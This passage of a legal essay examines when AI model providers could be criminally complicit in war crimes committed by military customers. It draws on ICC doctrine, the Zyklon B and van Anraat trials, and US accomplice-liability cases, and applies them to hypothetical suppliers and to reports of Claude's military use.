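None of these rulings binds the International Criminal Court (ICC). Article 25(3)(c) of its statute covers anyone who "aids, abets or otherwise assists" in a crime, but does not specify how much assistance is enough. In the Mbarushimana case in 2011, pre-trial judges suggested that the contribution should be substantial, as at the earlier tribunals. Trial judges took a different view in 2016, when they convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a former vice-president of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and four associates over the bribing of witnesses. They held that the help need not meet any particular threshold, provided that it furthered the offence. The appeal judges ruled on the case in 2018 without setting a general minimum.

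Coco describes the ICC's case law on this as less clear than that of the older tribunals, and cites scholars who see persuasive reasons to read a "substantial" threshold into the statute. The choice would matter most to a supplier that played a minor part, such as a company whose model translated one of many intercepted messages behind a strike. Under the 2016 view that could be enough for the conduct element. (The ICC statute also requires a purpose of facilitating the crime, which is a considerable obstacle for the prosecution.)

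Article 25(3)(d) of the statute covers contributions to a crime by a group acting with a common purpose. Coco suggests that it might apply to a technology supplier who "provides or maintains" an AI system while aware that the client intends to use it for crime. On that reading, maintenance alone could count as a contribution, which is relevant to supplier B. But the prosecution would first have to identify a group with a shared criminal purpose, and a unit whose members commit separate crimes through carelessness might not qualify.

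### Tracing a strike to an answer

The Perišić prosecution could not prove where the recovered shells had come from. A model may leave better evidence. If supplier D and the army both keep records, an investigator might be able to connect a single answer from D's model to a single strike. The records might show, for example, that on 14 July the unit asked the model to rank forty vehicles, an officer approved the top-ranked one, and a missile hit it nine minutes later. Supplier C has no such records, but the customer's network might.

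*Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), distinguishes between direct and indirect harm. An autonomous weapon does direct harm when it misidentifies a target and attacks it. A decision-support system does harm only indirectly, since it gives information or advice to a person who then decides. The provider of a decision-support system can still be accused of complicity, because an accomplice's help nearly always reaches the victim through someone else's decision.

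It does make the effect harder to measure. The officer may never have opened the list, in which case the ranking had no effect on the strike. Or he may have already chosen the vehicle and used the list only as confirmation. If the charge were instigation, meaning prompting someone to commit the crime, his earlier choice would defeat it, because, as Coco notes, nobody can instigate a person who has already fully resolved to commit the crime. But an accomplice who only assists need not change anyone's mind, so a ranking that helped the officer find the vehicle faster could still be substantial help.

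Often no single answer will stand out as the one that led to a strike. Over several weeks, a model might give a unit 300 answers, summarising reports, translating calls and comparing photographs, until the unit comes to believe that a certain house is a command post. The prosecution could then rely on the service as a whole, by showing that the unit used it to plan all its strikes, including the ones at issue. The rules on complicity allow such evidence. In the Kalimanzira case, from the Rwandan genocide, a government official had encouraged Tutsi refugees to gather on Kabuye hill and brought armed men to join the attack on them. The judges found his help substantial, even though the killing involved many people over a wide area and attackers who testified had not known about his help. Likewise, a provider's help can be substantial even if the officer using the software does not know which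 company's model is behind it.

But the service as a whole must have affected the particular strikes named in the charges. Showing that the model made the army more efficient in general would not be enough, just as showing that the soldiers were well fed would not be enough.

### Ranking, translation and storage

Ranking targets seems to be the gravest service a model might perform. The closest precedents are cases about people who pointed out victims. The Perišić majority mentioned several from the Rwandan genocide. Emmanuel Rukundo, a priest, identified Tutsis to the people who then killed them. François Karera, at a roadblock, told others to detain a man he had identified as a Tutsi, who was later murdered. A ranking of targets also identifies targets for armed people to attack. But Rukundo and Karera chose individuals themselves, whereas a provider supplies a tool that produces names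 or coordinates from the customer's data and instructions. That difference matters a great deal in judging what the provider knew, but less in judging how much the output contributed.

A ranking may also have more influence than its status as advice suggests, because it contributes more when officers check it less. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, discuss automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated recommendations, and warn that a system's design can lead officers to accept its suggestions uncritically. Speed makes this worse. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) cites reports that AI-assisted systems helped American forces in Iran identify, locate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That figure suggests that nobody could have rebuilt the list from scratch, though it does not show how long anyone spent on each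 target, since many officers may have worked in parallel.

Scharf and Bazzy propose that courts adapt the existing rules by treating AI systems as "digital subordinates" and "digital co-perpetrators". That might help where a machine's error leaves no obvious human culprit. It is unnecessary in an ordinary case of complicity, where some people supply a tool and others commit a crime with it. A court can then ask what the supplier contributed without deciding whether the tool is itself a subordinate or co-perpetrator.

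How much a service contributes depends on how it is used as well as on its type. If a translated phone call was the only reason the unit attacked a house, the translation contributed more than a target ranking that the officer ignored. Target ranking is likely to matter because it shapes the unit's decisions, and storage because a unit that keeps all its target files in one place can do little without them. A court could find either contribution substantial.

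### What 18,400 answers prove

From 1 June to 31 August, supplier D answers 920,000 requests, 18,400 of them from the targeting unit, while supplier A delivers nothing. This comparison is weaker evidence against D than it seems.

Most of the 920,000 requests have nothing to do with the strikes, and perhaps most of the 18,400 don't either. The unit sends 200 a day, and its staff may use the model for rosters, weather and summaries of long reports. If the staff asked for help in choosing targets ten times a day, or 920 times over the summer, and twelve of the answers fed into unlawful strikes, the case against D would depend on those twelve. One might be enough for a conviction. If none of the 18,400 answers had affected an unlawful strike, their number would not make up for that.

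A's servers, meanwhile, may be indispensable. Suppose the unit keeps its maps and target files on them and sends its orders through them. Every strike that summer then depends on servers that A delivered on 1 January. Help can count even if it comes before the crime and from far away, so A's one delivery may have had a substantial effect on every unlawful strike, while D's answers affected only some of them. Although D has done more since June than A has, A's delivery can still affect strikes long after it was made.

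The date of A's delivery would still help A in a court that followed Perišić. The majority there cited an earlier case in which a man had unloaded weapons six months before an attack, and the delay made it less likely that he had meant them for that attack. A delivered its servers five to eight months before the summer's strikes. That gap is a reason to doubt that A aimed its help at the strikes, but a poor reason to doubt that the servers helped, because a server works as well after eight months as when it is delivered.

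D has no such delay, because its answers may reach the unit minutes before a strike and keep arriving throughout the period of the crimes. The Perišić majority required separate proof of specific direction when the helper was remote, and named distance in time and in place as signs of remoteness. D is remote only in place, so it is uncertain whether the ruling would protect a hosted service as well as it protected a general who sent shells, and no court has decided the question. D could reply that 98 per cent of its answers went to other parts of the army.

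B and C fall in between. If one of B's servers fails on 10 July, and B repairs it the next day so that the unit can resume its strikes, the repair clearly affects what follows. If B only cleans a fan on a machine that would have run until winter anyway, the cleaning probably has no effect. C's replacement of the model on 1 July is harder to judge, because the April version would have served the unit almost as well. C's contribution is still more than the small improvement between the two versions, since help can count without being necessary. From the day the army installs the July version, every answer the unit receives comes from it, just as some of the militia's men rode in the third truck.

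The volume of use can still serve as evidence. In the Perišić case, the prosecution argued that the duration, frequency and intensity of the contact should count towards a substantial contribution. A unit that consults a model 200 times a day probably relies on it, which makes it more likely that the model played a part in any given strike, though a prosecutor would still have to prove what that part was.

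### Open to attack

The law of war draws a similar line between distant and close support, but for a different purpose. Armed forces may attack civilians only while those civilians are taking a direct part in hostilities. Under guidance the Red Cross committee published in 2009, an act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to harm one side's military operations, or to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected objects. The act must cause that harm directly, which the committee interprets to mean in a single causal step. It must also be designed to support one side against the other.

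Under this guidance, factory workers who make weapons are not taking a direct part in hostilities, because the weapons do no harm until somebody else decides to use them. A person who passes on a target's position for a particular attack is taking a direct part. Some military lawyers find the single-step test too narrow, but few would treat every arms worker as a target.

Model providers could have staff on both sides of the line. An engineer who trains next quarter's model resembles the factory worker. An engineer who sits with a targeting unit and helps it interpret the model's output during an attack may be taking a direct part in that attack. SIPRI expects companies' involvement to become particularly complex where armed forces lack the technical knowledge to manage their systems and depend on the supplier's advice during use. The supplier's staff will be close to the line more often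 as the army needs more of this advice during operations.

Different rules apply to buildings and equipment. A data centre becomes a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction would bring a definite military advantage. Even then, the attacker must take precautions and weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. In early 2026, Iran struck Amazon Web Services data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, which also provided many civilian services. According to ICT4Peace, a commercial data centre that supports military AI may be a lawful target in some circumstances, but the public record does not establish that these strikes were lawful.

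A person can be a lawful target without being guilty of a crime. A soldier who has never broken the law is a lawful target, and an engineer who helps him carry out a lawful strike may lose her protection from attack while she does so, even though there is no crime for her to be complicit in. A person can also be complicit in a crime without being a lawful target. A company officer who knowingly sends a murderous unit what it needs can be an accomplice even if his help is more than one causal step removed from the killing. The engineer regains her protection when she stops taking part, but the officer remains answerable for the help he has already given.

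## What the provider knows, and when

An answer from supplier D's model could lead directly to an unlawful strike without making D complicit, if nobody at D knew what the targeting unit was doing. An accomplice must know that the principal is committing a wrong, or is about to, and that she is helping. An officer of D who reads that the unit is bombing markets, but believes that it uses the model only for payroll, knows about the wrong but not that she is assisting it.

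A provider can be complicit without knowing the date or target of a strike. In the Furundžija case, the ICTY's trial judges said that a helper who realises the principal will probably commit one of several crimes is guilty if the principal commits any of them. But the provider must know the essential features of the crime, including whatever state of mind makes the principal's act criminal. Suppose an officer of the provider learns that a strike killed forty civilians, and believes that the unit checked carefully and mistook them for soldiers. She knows about the deaths but does not know of a war crime. A provider can get casualty figures much more easily than evidence of what a commander was thinking.

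### From certainty to carelessness

If the unit's commander told the officer that he would bomb a clinic full of patients tomorrow, any court would find that she knew. The ICC's statute defines knowledge of a consequence as awareness that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", a standard close to certainty.

More often she would know only that a crime was probable. After reading the report of 1 June, she might think it likely that the unit will go on striking unlawfully. That would be enough under Furundžija, though perhaps not at the ICC. Dutch courts require less, because under their doctrine of conditional intent an accomplice need only have knowingly accepted a reasonable chance of the crime. The Court of Appeal in 's-Hertogenbosch considered that doctrine in the *"Kouwenhoven" Case* (2017), when it convicted a Dutch timber trader who had supplied arms to Charles Taylor's forces.

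Wilful blindness means strongly suspecting a fact and avoiding the step that would confirm it. In 2011 the US Supreme Court applied the idea to a company that had copied a rival's deep fryer and asked a lawyer to check for patent infringement without telling him about the copying. The Court held that a defendant who believes a fact is highly probable, and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it, can be treated like one who knows. The ICC's statute does not mention wilful blindness, so a prosecutor there would have to argue that it amounts to awareness.

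Mere foreseeability is weaker still. The officer never thought about what the unit was doing, though a sensible person in her position would have guessed. Her carelessness can support some civil claims and a good deal of moral criticism, but it is not normally enough for criminal complicity.

These distinctions are harder to apply in court than to state, because defendants seldom admit what they knew. Judges have to infer it, and the trials of men who supplied chemicals to Nazi Germany and Iraq show how differently they can do so.

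### The same gas, two trials

In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from Tesch and Stabenow, a pest control firm, for supplying Zyklon B to concentration camps knowing that the SS would use it to kill people. *The Zyklon B Case*, a law report of the trial, describes the firm as the exclusive agent for the gas east of the Elbe. The firm took the orders, and the manufacturers shipped the gas directly to the customers.

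The evidence against Bruno Tesch, the owner, came mainly from his staff. Emil Sehm, a former bookkeeper, testified that in autumn 1942 he had found a travel report in the firm's files in which Tesch described a meeting with military leaders. They had told Tesch that burying the Jews they shot was becoming unhygienic, and proposed killing them with prussic acid, the main ingredient of Zyklon B. Tesch, he had written, suggested releasing the gas in a closed space, as was done with vermin, and offered to train SS men. One stenographer remembered a statement in a report that the gas could kill human beings. Another said Tesch had told her that people were already being killed with it, and that he had seemed as shocked as she was.

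Tesch denied all of it. His lawyer asked why a careful man would dictate a state secret and leave it where any clerk could read it. The prosecutor conceded that the SS worked in such secrecy that Tesch had very little direct knowledge of what it did with the gas.

Nobody presented evidence of any document or conversation showing that Karl Weinbacher, Tesch's deputy, knew anything. But he ran the firm while Tesch was travelling, which could be up to 200 days a year. He could read the travel reports and the accounts, and he earned a commission on profits. The judge advocate, the lawyer who advised the court, said that the prosecution's real case against Weinbacher was the "general atmosphere and conditions of the firm". The court convicted both men, and they were hanged.

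The court acquitted the technician, Joachim Drosihn. He had inspected delousing chambers at two camps, and said he had told Tesch that he saw things there contrary to human dignity. The judge advocate told the court that if Drosihn could neither influence nor prevent the deliveries to Auschwitz, he was not guilty, whatever he knew. The law report gives no reasons for the verdicts, so it is unclear whether the court acquitted him because it thought he lacked knowledge or because it thought he had no influence over the deliveries.

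An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted executives of IG Farben, the German chemical group, of supplying Zyklon B for murder. According to the tribunal, Farben owned 42.5 per cent of Degesch, the company that marketed the gas, and three of the defendants sat on Degesch's eleven-member board. The judges accepted that Degesch had supplied large quantities to the SS, which used the gas for mass murder. But the board rarely met, its reports were not very informative, and the manager, Gerhard Peters, ran the business. The tribunal held that even someone who knew of large shipments to the camps would not necessarily have known their purpose, because crowded and insanitary camps needed the gas as an insecticide.

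BASF's history *Chemical Warfare Agents and Zyklon B* adds that sales did not rise significantly after the killings at Auschwitz began. BASF was once part of Farben and so has an interest in that account, but Weinbacher's lawyer had argued similarly in Hamburg. He said that killing even a million people took so little gas, compared with killing insects, that nobody reading the sales figures would have noticed.

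Unlike the Farben directors, Peters knew about the extermination programme. An SS man named Gerstein told him about it in the summer of 1943, after swearing him to secrecy on pain of death. Peters testified that he had kept the secret from the board. He was later tried, and JTA's *supplier of cyanide used in killing jews at auschwitz acquitted* reports that, although he had known about the killing, a German judge finally cleared him because there was no "conclusive proof" that the killers had used the gas he supplied to Auschwitz.

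The Hamburg and Nuremberg verdicts are partly consistent. Witnesses said Tesch had described the plan in his own dictation, while the Farben directors were several steps removed from the sales. Weinbacher's conviction is harder to reconcile with Nuremberg because it rested on his position, his access to the files and the size of the orders. A court using the Nuremberg judges' reasoning might well have acquitted him.

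Under the Nuremberg approach, supplier D's 18,400 answers would prove little about what it knew, because a targeting unit has many lawful uses for a model. A prosecutor would look instead for D's equivalent of the travel report, such as an engineer's note of a military briefing, and ask who had read it. A head of government sales who approved the unit's account and saw every such note would be in Weinbacher's position. An engineer who heard the same briefing but had no say over which customers D served would be closer to Drosihn's.

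### Twenty shipments to Iraq

Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, supplied Saddam Hussein's government with more than 1,100 tons of thiodiglycol, a chemical used to make mustard gas. Iraq used the gas against Iranian soldiers and civilians and against Kurds in northern Iraq. Dutch courts convicted van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for these deliveries but acquitted him of complicity in genocide.

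The International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat* summarises the appeal judges' 2007 reasoning on the war crimes. They reasoned that because Van Anraat knew that his chemical went into mustard gas and that Iraq was fighting a long war, he knew that Iraq would use the gas in the ordinary course of events. He also knew that Iraq had already used it.

The length of Van Anraat's trade counted against him. The European Court of Human Rights' *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010), which quotes the Dutch judgment at length, records twenty shipments between 1985 and early 1988. The appeal judges noted that he kept supplying while many, if not all, other suppliers stopped under international pressure. A trader who sold one drum in 1984 could have claimed not to know what it was for, but that claim would have been very hard to believe by the twentieth shipment.

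Genocide is different because it requires an intent to destroy a group. The trial judges found that the campaign against the Kurds was genocidal, but held that an accomplice must know of the principal's genocidal intent. According to the International Crimes Database, they acquitted van Anraat of complicity in genocide because the evidence did not show that he knew, when he delivered the chemical, that he was contributing to attacks aimed at destroying the Kurdish population. The appeal judges did not decide whether the law required actual knowledge, because the evidence did not meet even the lower Dutch standard, under which accepting a reasonable chance is enough. Van der Wilt (2008), in *Genocide v. war crimes in the Van Anraat appeal*, observes that the two courts gave significantly different grounds for the same acquittal.

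The dates help explain it. Van Anraat's deliveries stopped in the spring of 1988. Iraq gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja that March, and its heavy attacks on Kurdish villages continued until September. Much of what later revealed the campaign's aim had not yet happened when he was shipping the chemical.

Van Anraat's war crimes conviction is of limited use as a precedent against AI companies. A treaty had banned the use of poison gas in war since 1925, so anyone who knew that Iraq would use the gas in war knew that Iraq would be committing a crime. But armies can use AI models lawfully, even to choose targets. A provider that learns its model is being used at the front is therefore in much the same position as van Anraat was on the genocide charge. It knows that the customer is attacking people, but to be complicit it would also have to know what makes the attacks criminal.

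### While there is still time to stop

Justus Rosemond went to a park with two companions to sell a pound of marijuana. A buyer punched one of them and ran off with the drugs. One of the sellers fired at him, but witnesses disagreed about which one. Prosecutors charged Rosemond with using a gun in a drug deal, and argued that even if he had not fired it, he had aided the man who did. The trial judge told the jury that it could convict Rosemond as an accomplice if he took part in the deal and knew that his companion used a gun, but did not say when he had to have known.

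In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that an accomplice needs advance knowledge, which it defined as knowledge "at a time the accomplice can do something with it", above all by walking away. If Rosemond first learned of the gun when he heard the shots, he never chose to take part in an armed drug deal.

"Advance" is slightly misleading, as Justice Alito complained in a partial dissent. Under the ruling (text on FindLaw), someone who notices the gun halfway through the deal can still have advance knowledge if he could realistically have left at that point. In a footnote, the Court adds that a jury may infer knowledge from someone's staying after a gun appeared. In another, it leaves open the case of a gun shop owner who sells to a criminal, "knowing but not caring" what he will do with the weapon. A model provider is more like the shop owner than like Rosemond,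 so the ruling does not settle when a provider is guilty. Its point about timing is still persuasive, and the Dutch trial judges also asked what van Anraat knew when he made his deliveries.

Supplier A's knowledge matters on 1 January, when it sold the servers, and supplier B's matters at each repair. If nobody at A had any reason to suspect the unit at the time of the sale, the report of 1 June came too late to make the sale complicit. It would be different if A had already read about similar strikes.

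Learning the truth in June does not make D complicit in strikes that its answers assisted in March. But each time D helps from 1 June on, it knows more than it did in March, and it can still stop helping. D needs time to read the report, check it and identify the unit's account. If that takes a week, D will answer another 1,400 requests before it finishes. Under Rosemond's reasoning, D has a fair excuse for the earliest of those answers, but not for any it gives in August.

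D is acting every day that it hosts the model, because its staff keep the model running and the unit gets no answers unless they do. D might object that software answers each request automatically, so its managers' failure to turn the service off after 1 January was only an omission. But the company can act without its managers approving each answer.

Supplier C is the difficult case, because the report came out between two of its deliveries. C could argue that the July delivery was part of a contract it signed in January, so only what it knew in January should count. On that view, a supplier could sign a ten-year contract and nothing it learned afterwards would count against it.

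Van Anraat's case supports the opposite view. Only three letters of credit, the bank documents that guaranteed payment, covered his twenty shipments, yet the appeal judges described him as supplying many times over several years. C also has more to decide each quarter than a chemicals dealer filling an order, because it shapes how each new version behaves. The July delivery is best understood as a fresh act, to be judged by what C knew on 1 July.

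So C is not complicit in the June strikes, which the unit planned with a version that C delivered in ignorance and could no longer reach. C risks complicity only once the army starts using the July version. If the army first tests that version for three weeks, the unit keeps using the old one until 22 July. Any warning C receives during those three weeks also matters if C can still ask for the new version back.

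### Claude in Venezuela and Iran

Suppliers A to D have a credible public report. In practice, a provider may have to work from rumours, because armed forces keep their operations secret. The known facts about Claude show how little information may be available.

American forces attacked Venezuela in January 2026 and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026), published in March, says that they "reportedly" used Claude in the attack, but not what for. It is more definite about the war in Iran. It states that the Maven Smart System, a targeting and intelligence platform whose lead contractor is Palantir, includes Claude, and that the military uses Claude to speed up target analysis, produce other intelligence and simulate battles. It adds that the Pentagon reportedly uses AI to recommend hundreds of targets and even to assess whether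 attacking them would be legal.

The government's own documents confirm part of this. The under secretary's memorandum against Anthropic, quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, refers to the company's technology in "our warfighting systems" at a time of active military operations. It does not name an operation, and none of this shows that Claude contributed to a particular unlawful strike.

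The memorandum also complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned such a use. *Trump team livid about Dario Amodei's principled stand* (Gioino, 2026) repeats a press report that a senior Anthropic official had asked a Palantir executive how Claude was used in the Maduro raid, and that the executive took the question as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic replied that it had not discussed specific operations with the Department, or raised concerns with industry partners outside "routine discussions on strictly technical matters".

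The court never resolved what the question meant. In a later declaration, the under secretary mentioned a comment by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor, but identified no attempt by Anthropic to stop the use. The court found nothing to show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, law or morality, or something else. Both sides accepted that Amodei had told the Department that Anthropic had no objection to the use.

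If the question was technical, Anthropic's denial and the government's account could both be true. Either way, someone at Anthropic had learned enough about an operation to ask about it, even though the company cannot see the Department's prompts. Amodei's assurance also suggests that he knew something about the use he was accepting. But that use may have been lawful, and knowing that a customer has used a model in a raid is very different from knowing that it has used one to commit a crime.

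### Reasons for not looking

A provider that cannot read its customer's prompts may be ignorant of what they contain, or it may have avoided finding out. It may also have good security reasons for not reading them. A spy who obtained a log of a targeting unit's requests could learn what the army was looking for and what it had failed to find. If the provider keeps a copy, a foreign intelligence service has a second place to steal it from. The American statute on supply chain risks expressly includes the danger that an adversary might use a supplier's product to "surveil" a national security system. A defence ministry worried about hidden access is unlikely to welcome a provider's request to read every prompt.

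Privacy is another reason not to let a company's staff read the requests. They may contain intercepted calls, photographs and names, many of them belonging to people who have done nothing wrong, and staff access would expose that information to more strangers.

These are sufficient reasons to build a sealed system, and a company that builds one before it suspects anything is not wilfully blind. Wilful blindness requires a strong suspicion about a particular fact, and a general awareness that armies sometimes commit crimes is not enough. The conclusion changes if the company already suspected this customer and chose the sealed version so that it could later deny knowing. Security would then be an excuse, even if it would have been a good reason for another company to build the same system. An email with the words "better if we can't see" would be damaging evidence of that motive.

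Once C reads the report of 1 June, the seal explains much less of its ignorance. C still cannot see the prompts, but it can ask the army whether the unit uses its model and whether anyone has investigated the strikes. It can also ask an official with clearance for a summary of the unit's use. A provider can examine its own records too, as Microsoft did when it investigated an Israeli military customer without reading the customer's data. If C's managers strongly suspect that the report is true and tell their staff not to ask, they are avoiding the step that would confirm it. If they ask and the army refuses to answer, they are not wilfully blind. But they may still think the crimes probable, which would be enough for a court that accepts awareness of a probability.

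A company can lose contracts by asking how the military uses its model. The under secretary's memorandum cited the Anthropic executive's question as worsening the company's "hostile posture", and so as part of the case for excluding it. The court in California held the exclusion unlawful, but other companies will have noticed that a question to a contractor ended up in a government file. Fear of losing a contract is an understandable reason to keep quiet, but unlike the need to protect the army's secrets, it doesn't excuse a company for failing to find out whether it is helping to kill civilians.

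D has less excuse than C if it can read the requests. It can examine only the unit's traffic, which is 2 per cent of the army's total, and this is much less intrusive than reading everything. The requests alone may not reveal which strikes were unlawful, but D could compare the dates and places in the report with what the unit asked on those days. If they match, D's officers will know that their model helped with the strikes in the report, and the unit's next request may arrive within minutes.

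## Whether the provider must intend the wrong

Suppose supplier D finds that the targeting unit's requests match the report of 1 June. D's head of government sales now knows that the model helped the unit bomb a market, and she expects it to help again. She leaves the unit's account open because she wants the army to renew its contract, though she does not want anyone bombed.

Some courts apply the knowledge standard, under which an accomplice need only know that her help assists the wrong. Others apply the purpose standard, under which she must help in order to make the wrong easier. Most suppliers want to be paid and have no wish for their customers to commit war crimes, so a case against one may depend entirely on which standard the court uses.

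### Knowledge or purpose

The tribunals for Yugoslavia and Sierra Leone used the knowledge standard, which they took from customary international law. Coco illustrates how this differs from a purpose standard with an intelligence officer who oversees an AI system that flags people by ethnicity and religion. The officer recognises that others could misuse the system, but thinks national security justifies it. The government then uses the flags to round up members of one group. The officer is aware of the danger but does not necessarily want to help persecute anyone, so in Coco's view his guilt would depend on whether the law requires purpose.

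American lawyers had the same argument in the 1950s, when the American Law Institute was drafting the Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal law. The drafters first proposed that anyone who knowingly gave substantial help should be an accomplice. The institute's members rejected this and required that the helper intend to further the crime, largely out of concern for ordinary traders. Under the drafters' rule, a shopkeeper who learned of a customer's criminal plans would have had to refuse to sell him rope or risk punishment for his crime. New York later adopted a compromise, a lesser offence of "criminal facilitation" for people who help with a crime they believe is probable.

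The case for the knowledge standard is that a customer's victims are harmed just as much when the supplier is indifferent to their deaths as when it intends them. A purpose standard also tends to cover fanatics who supply an army because they share its hatreds, but not professional suppliers who sell for money. A knowledge standard would still protect shopkeepers who sell rope, since few will ever know the essential features of a customer's crime. For war crimes, that is probably enough protection for trade, but the states that wrote the Rome Statute chose a purpose standard.

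### "For the purpose of facilitating"

Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute applies to a person who assists a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and it expressly includes providing the means to commit the crime. This is clearly meant to cover suppliers, but only those who act with that purpose.

An accomplice must intend to assist the crime. Coco points out that she need not share the principal's own state of mind, so someone who intentionally assists a genocide need only be aware that the principal intends to destroy the group. The trial judges in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba and his associates held in 2016 that an accomplice must act with the aim of facilitating the offence, and that knowing her conduct will assist it is not enough.

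Some scholars would read "purpose" more loosely, using the definition of intent in Article 30 of the statute, under which near-certainty about a consequence counts as intending it. D's head of sales would then be guilty if she was practically certain that the next answers would help the unit bomb another market. The statute's wording counts against this reading, because the drafters could have relied on Article 30's "intent and knowledge" here but added "purpose".

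Even on the strict reading, purpose is different from motive. Suppose D sends an engineer to work with the unit. The commander tells her that he means to bomb funerals and asks her to set up the model to find where the next ones will be. She takes no pleasure in this and does it because it is her job. But she is trying to find funerals for him to bomb, and if her search found none, she would think it had failed and try to fix it. She has the purpose of facilitating the crime, even if only as a means of earning her salary.

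The head of sales, by contrast, does not have the purpose of facilitating the strikes, although she knows that D is facilitating them. Her plan would succeed just as well if the unit stopped bombing markets and used the model only for rosters. On the strict reading, the ICC could not convict her under Article 25(3)(c).

### Contributing to a group's crime

She might still be guilty under Article 25(3)(d), which covers contributions to a group's crime. The contribution must be intentional, and the contributor must either aim to further the group's criminal activity or act "in the knowledge of the intention of the group to commit the crime". The second option restores the knowledge standard for crimes committed by groups.

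A dealer who knowingly sells a rifle to a lone murderer, caring only about the price, is not an accomplice under Article 25(3)(c), but he can be guilty under Article 25(3)(d) if he sells it to three men who have agreed on a murder. This difference is a little strange, though groups may be more dangerous than individuals, which partly justifies it. Armies act in groups, so a prosecutor pursuing a military supplier will often prefer Article 25(3)(d).

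The ICC applied it to Germain Katanga, who led a militia in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In February 2003, fighters attacked the village of Bogoro, where a rival militia had a camp, and murdered civilians, looted, and destroyed houses. Prosecutors charged Katanga as a principal, but in 2014 a majority of the judges convicted him as an accessory and later sentenced him to 12 years in prison. Scharf and Bazzy recount that he had coordinated the movement of arms and fighters from his base at Aveba. The majority found that he had contributed significantly to the crimes and knew that the group intended to commit them. It did not have to find that his purpose in supplying the weapons was to have civilians killed.

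The attackers also wanted to drive out the rival militia, which was a military aim. That aim did not clear Katanga, because the majority found that the attackers meant to attack the civilians too. Likewise, a provider could not escape liability by showing that the unit it served also struck enemy soldiers, if the unit's leaders had agreed to bomb markets.

But the judges acquitted Katanga over the rapes at Bogoro. They accepted that fighters had raped women there, but not that rape was part of the group's common purpose. The prosecution therefore has to connect each type of crime to what the group set out to do.

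Scharf and Bazzy read the case more loosely. They say Katanga was aware of the "likelihood" of the crimes, and they treat the judgment as a model for holding programmers and procurement officers responsible for systems they know carry a substantial risk of unlawful harm. At one point they extend liability to people who "should have known" that their work helped an army bypass legal safeguards. They argue this would remove developers' incentive to stay ignorant of how their systems work.

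That incentive is real, but their solution goes beyond the statute, which requires knowledge of the group's intention. A rule about knowing contributions would not remove the incentive, because a developer could still reduce its liability by avoiding knowledge. Only the "should have known" version would remove it, and that version makes carelessness enough for liability. Coco stays closer to the statute's text. He would hold a supplier liable only if it knowingly helped an identifiable group with a shared criminal purpose.

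The difference matters to providers of AI targeting systems. Suppose the report of 1 June shows only that the unit's officers approve strikes too quickly and keep hitting the wrong houses. Scharf and Bazzy's approach might make D's staff accessories, since they know that the system is part of a dangerous process. They are not accessories on Coco's reading, because nobody in the unit has agreed to attack civilians. If the report instead reproduces an order to hit markets at midday, and officers have carried it out, there is a group with a criminal purpose. If the head of sales reads the order and believes it is real, she has the knowledge that Article 25(3)(d) requires. Leaving the account open then exposes her to far more legal risk than Article 25(3)(c) alone would suggest.

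### Sugar, morphine and telephone messages

Where a court requires purpose, prosecutors will rarely find direct evidence that an executive wanted war crimes to happen, so they will have to infer purpose from conduct. They may argue that nobody keeps supplying a criminal for years without meaning to help him. American judges have long experience with that argument.

The early cases concern criminal conspiracy, an agreement to commit a crime. Conspiracy requires more than help, but the judges still had to decide when a seller who knows of a buyer's crime also intends to further it.

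In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the defendants sold sugar, yeast and cans that ended up with illegal distillers. The Supreme Court held that they were not conspirators, because the evidence did not show that they knew of any conspiracy among the distillers. Judge Learned Hand had gone further in the court below, where he reasoned that even a seller who knows of the buyer's crime is a conspirator only if he in some way makes the venture his own and has a stake in its outcome.

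The Supreme Court reached the opposite result three years later in *Direct Sales v. United States*. Direct Sales was a drug wholesaler in Buffalo that sold by mail order and offered steep discounts for bulk purchases. From 1933 to 1940 it supplied morphine to John Tate, a doctor in a small town in South Carolina, who was selling it illegally. By late 1939 it was sending him enough for about 400 doses a day. The federal narcotics bureau had told the company that an average doctor needed no more than about 400 small tablets a year.

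The Court upheld the company's conviction. It reasoned that the law restricts morphine because the drug is dangerous, so a seller of morphine has more reason than a seller of sugar to notice what a buyer is doing. A single sale might not have been enough, but the company had sold on this scale for years, used discounts to encourage large orders, and profited from them. This allowed the jury to infer that the company meant to help Tate.

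Louis Lauria ran a telephone answering service in Los Angeles. He knew that some of his customers were prostitutes, and told the police that he tolerated them as long as they paid their bills. In *People v. Lauria* (1967), a California appeal court held that this was not enough for a charge of conspiracy to commit prostitution. The court said a jury could infer intent from knowledge if the supplier had a stake in the crime, for example by charging criminals inflated prices; if his product had no lawful use; if the buyer ordered far more than any lawful business would need; or if criminals made up a large share of the supplier's trade. The prosecution had shown none of this, and Lauria took messages for prostitutes on the same terms as for everyone else.

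Prostitution was a minor offence, but the judges thought that knowledge alone might be enough to show intent if the crime was serious. They gave the example of a supplier who sells equipment knowing that the customer will use it to commit a grave felony. The remark did not decide Lauria's case, but it would weigh heavily against anyone who relied on that case to defend continued service to a unit that is killing civilians.

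These cases give only limited support to the idea that repeated supply proves purpose. Direct Sales's purpose could be inferred because it sold more morphine than an honest doctor could use. An honest targeting unit has no comparable limit on the number of questions it might ask a model. Two hundred requests a day is unremarkable, and a rise to two thousand might mean only that the unit had started using the model to translate its mail.

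Repetition is better evidence of knowledge than of intent, as it was against van Anraat. By the end of August, D is either indifferent to the strikes or wants them to succeed. Another month of the same service would not show which is true, because D would keep the account open in either case. The prosecution needs evidence of conduct that would make little sense unless D was trying to help with the strikes.

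### An internet company and 163,148 warnings

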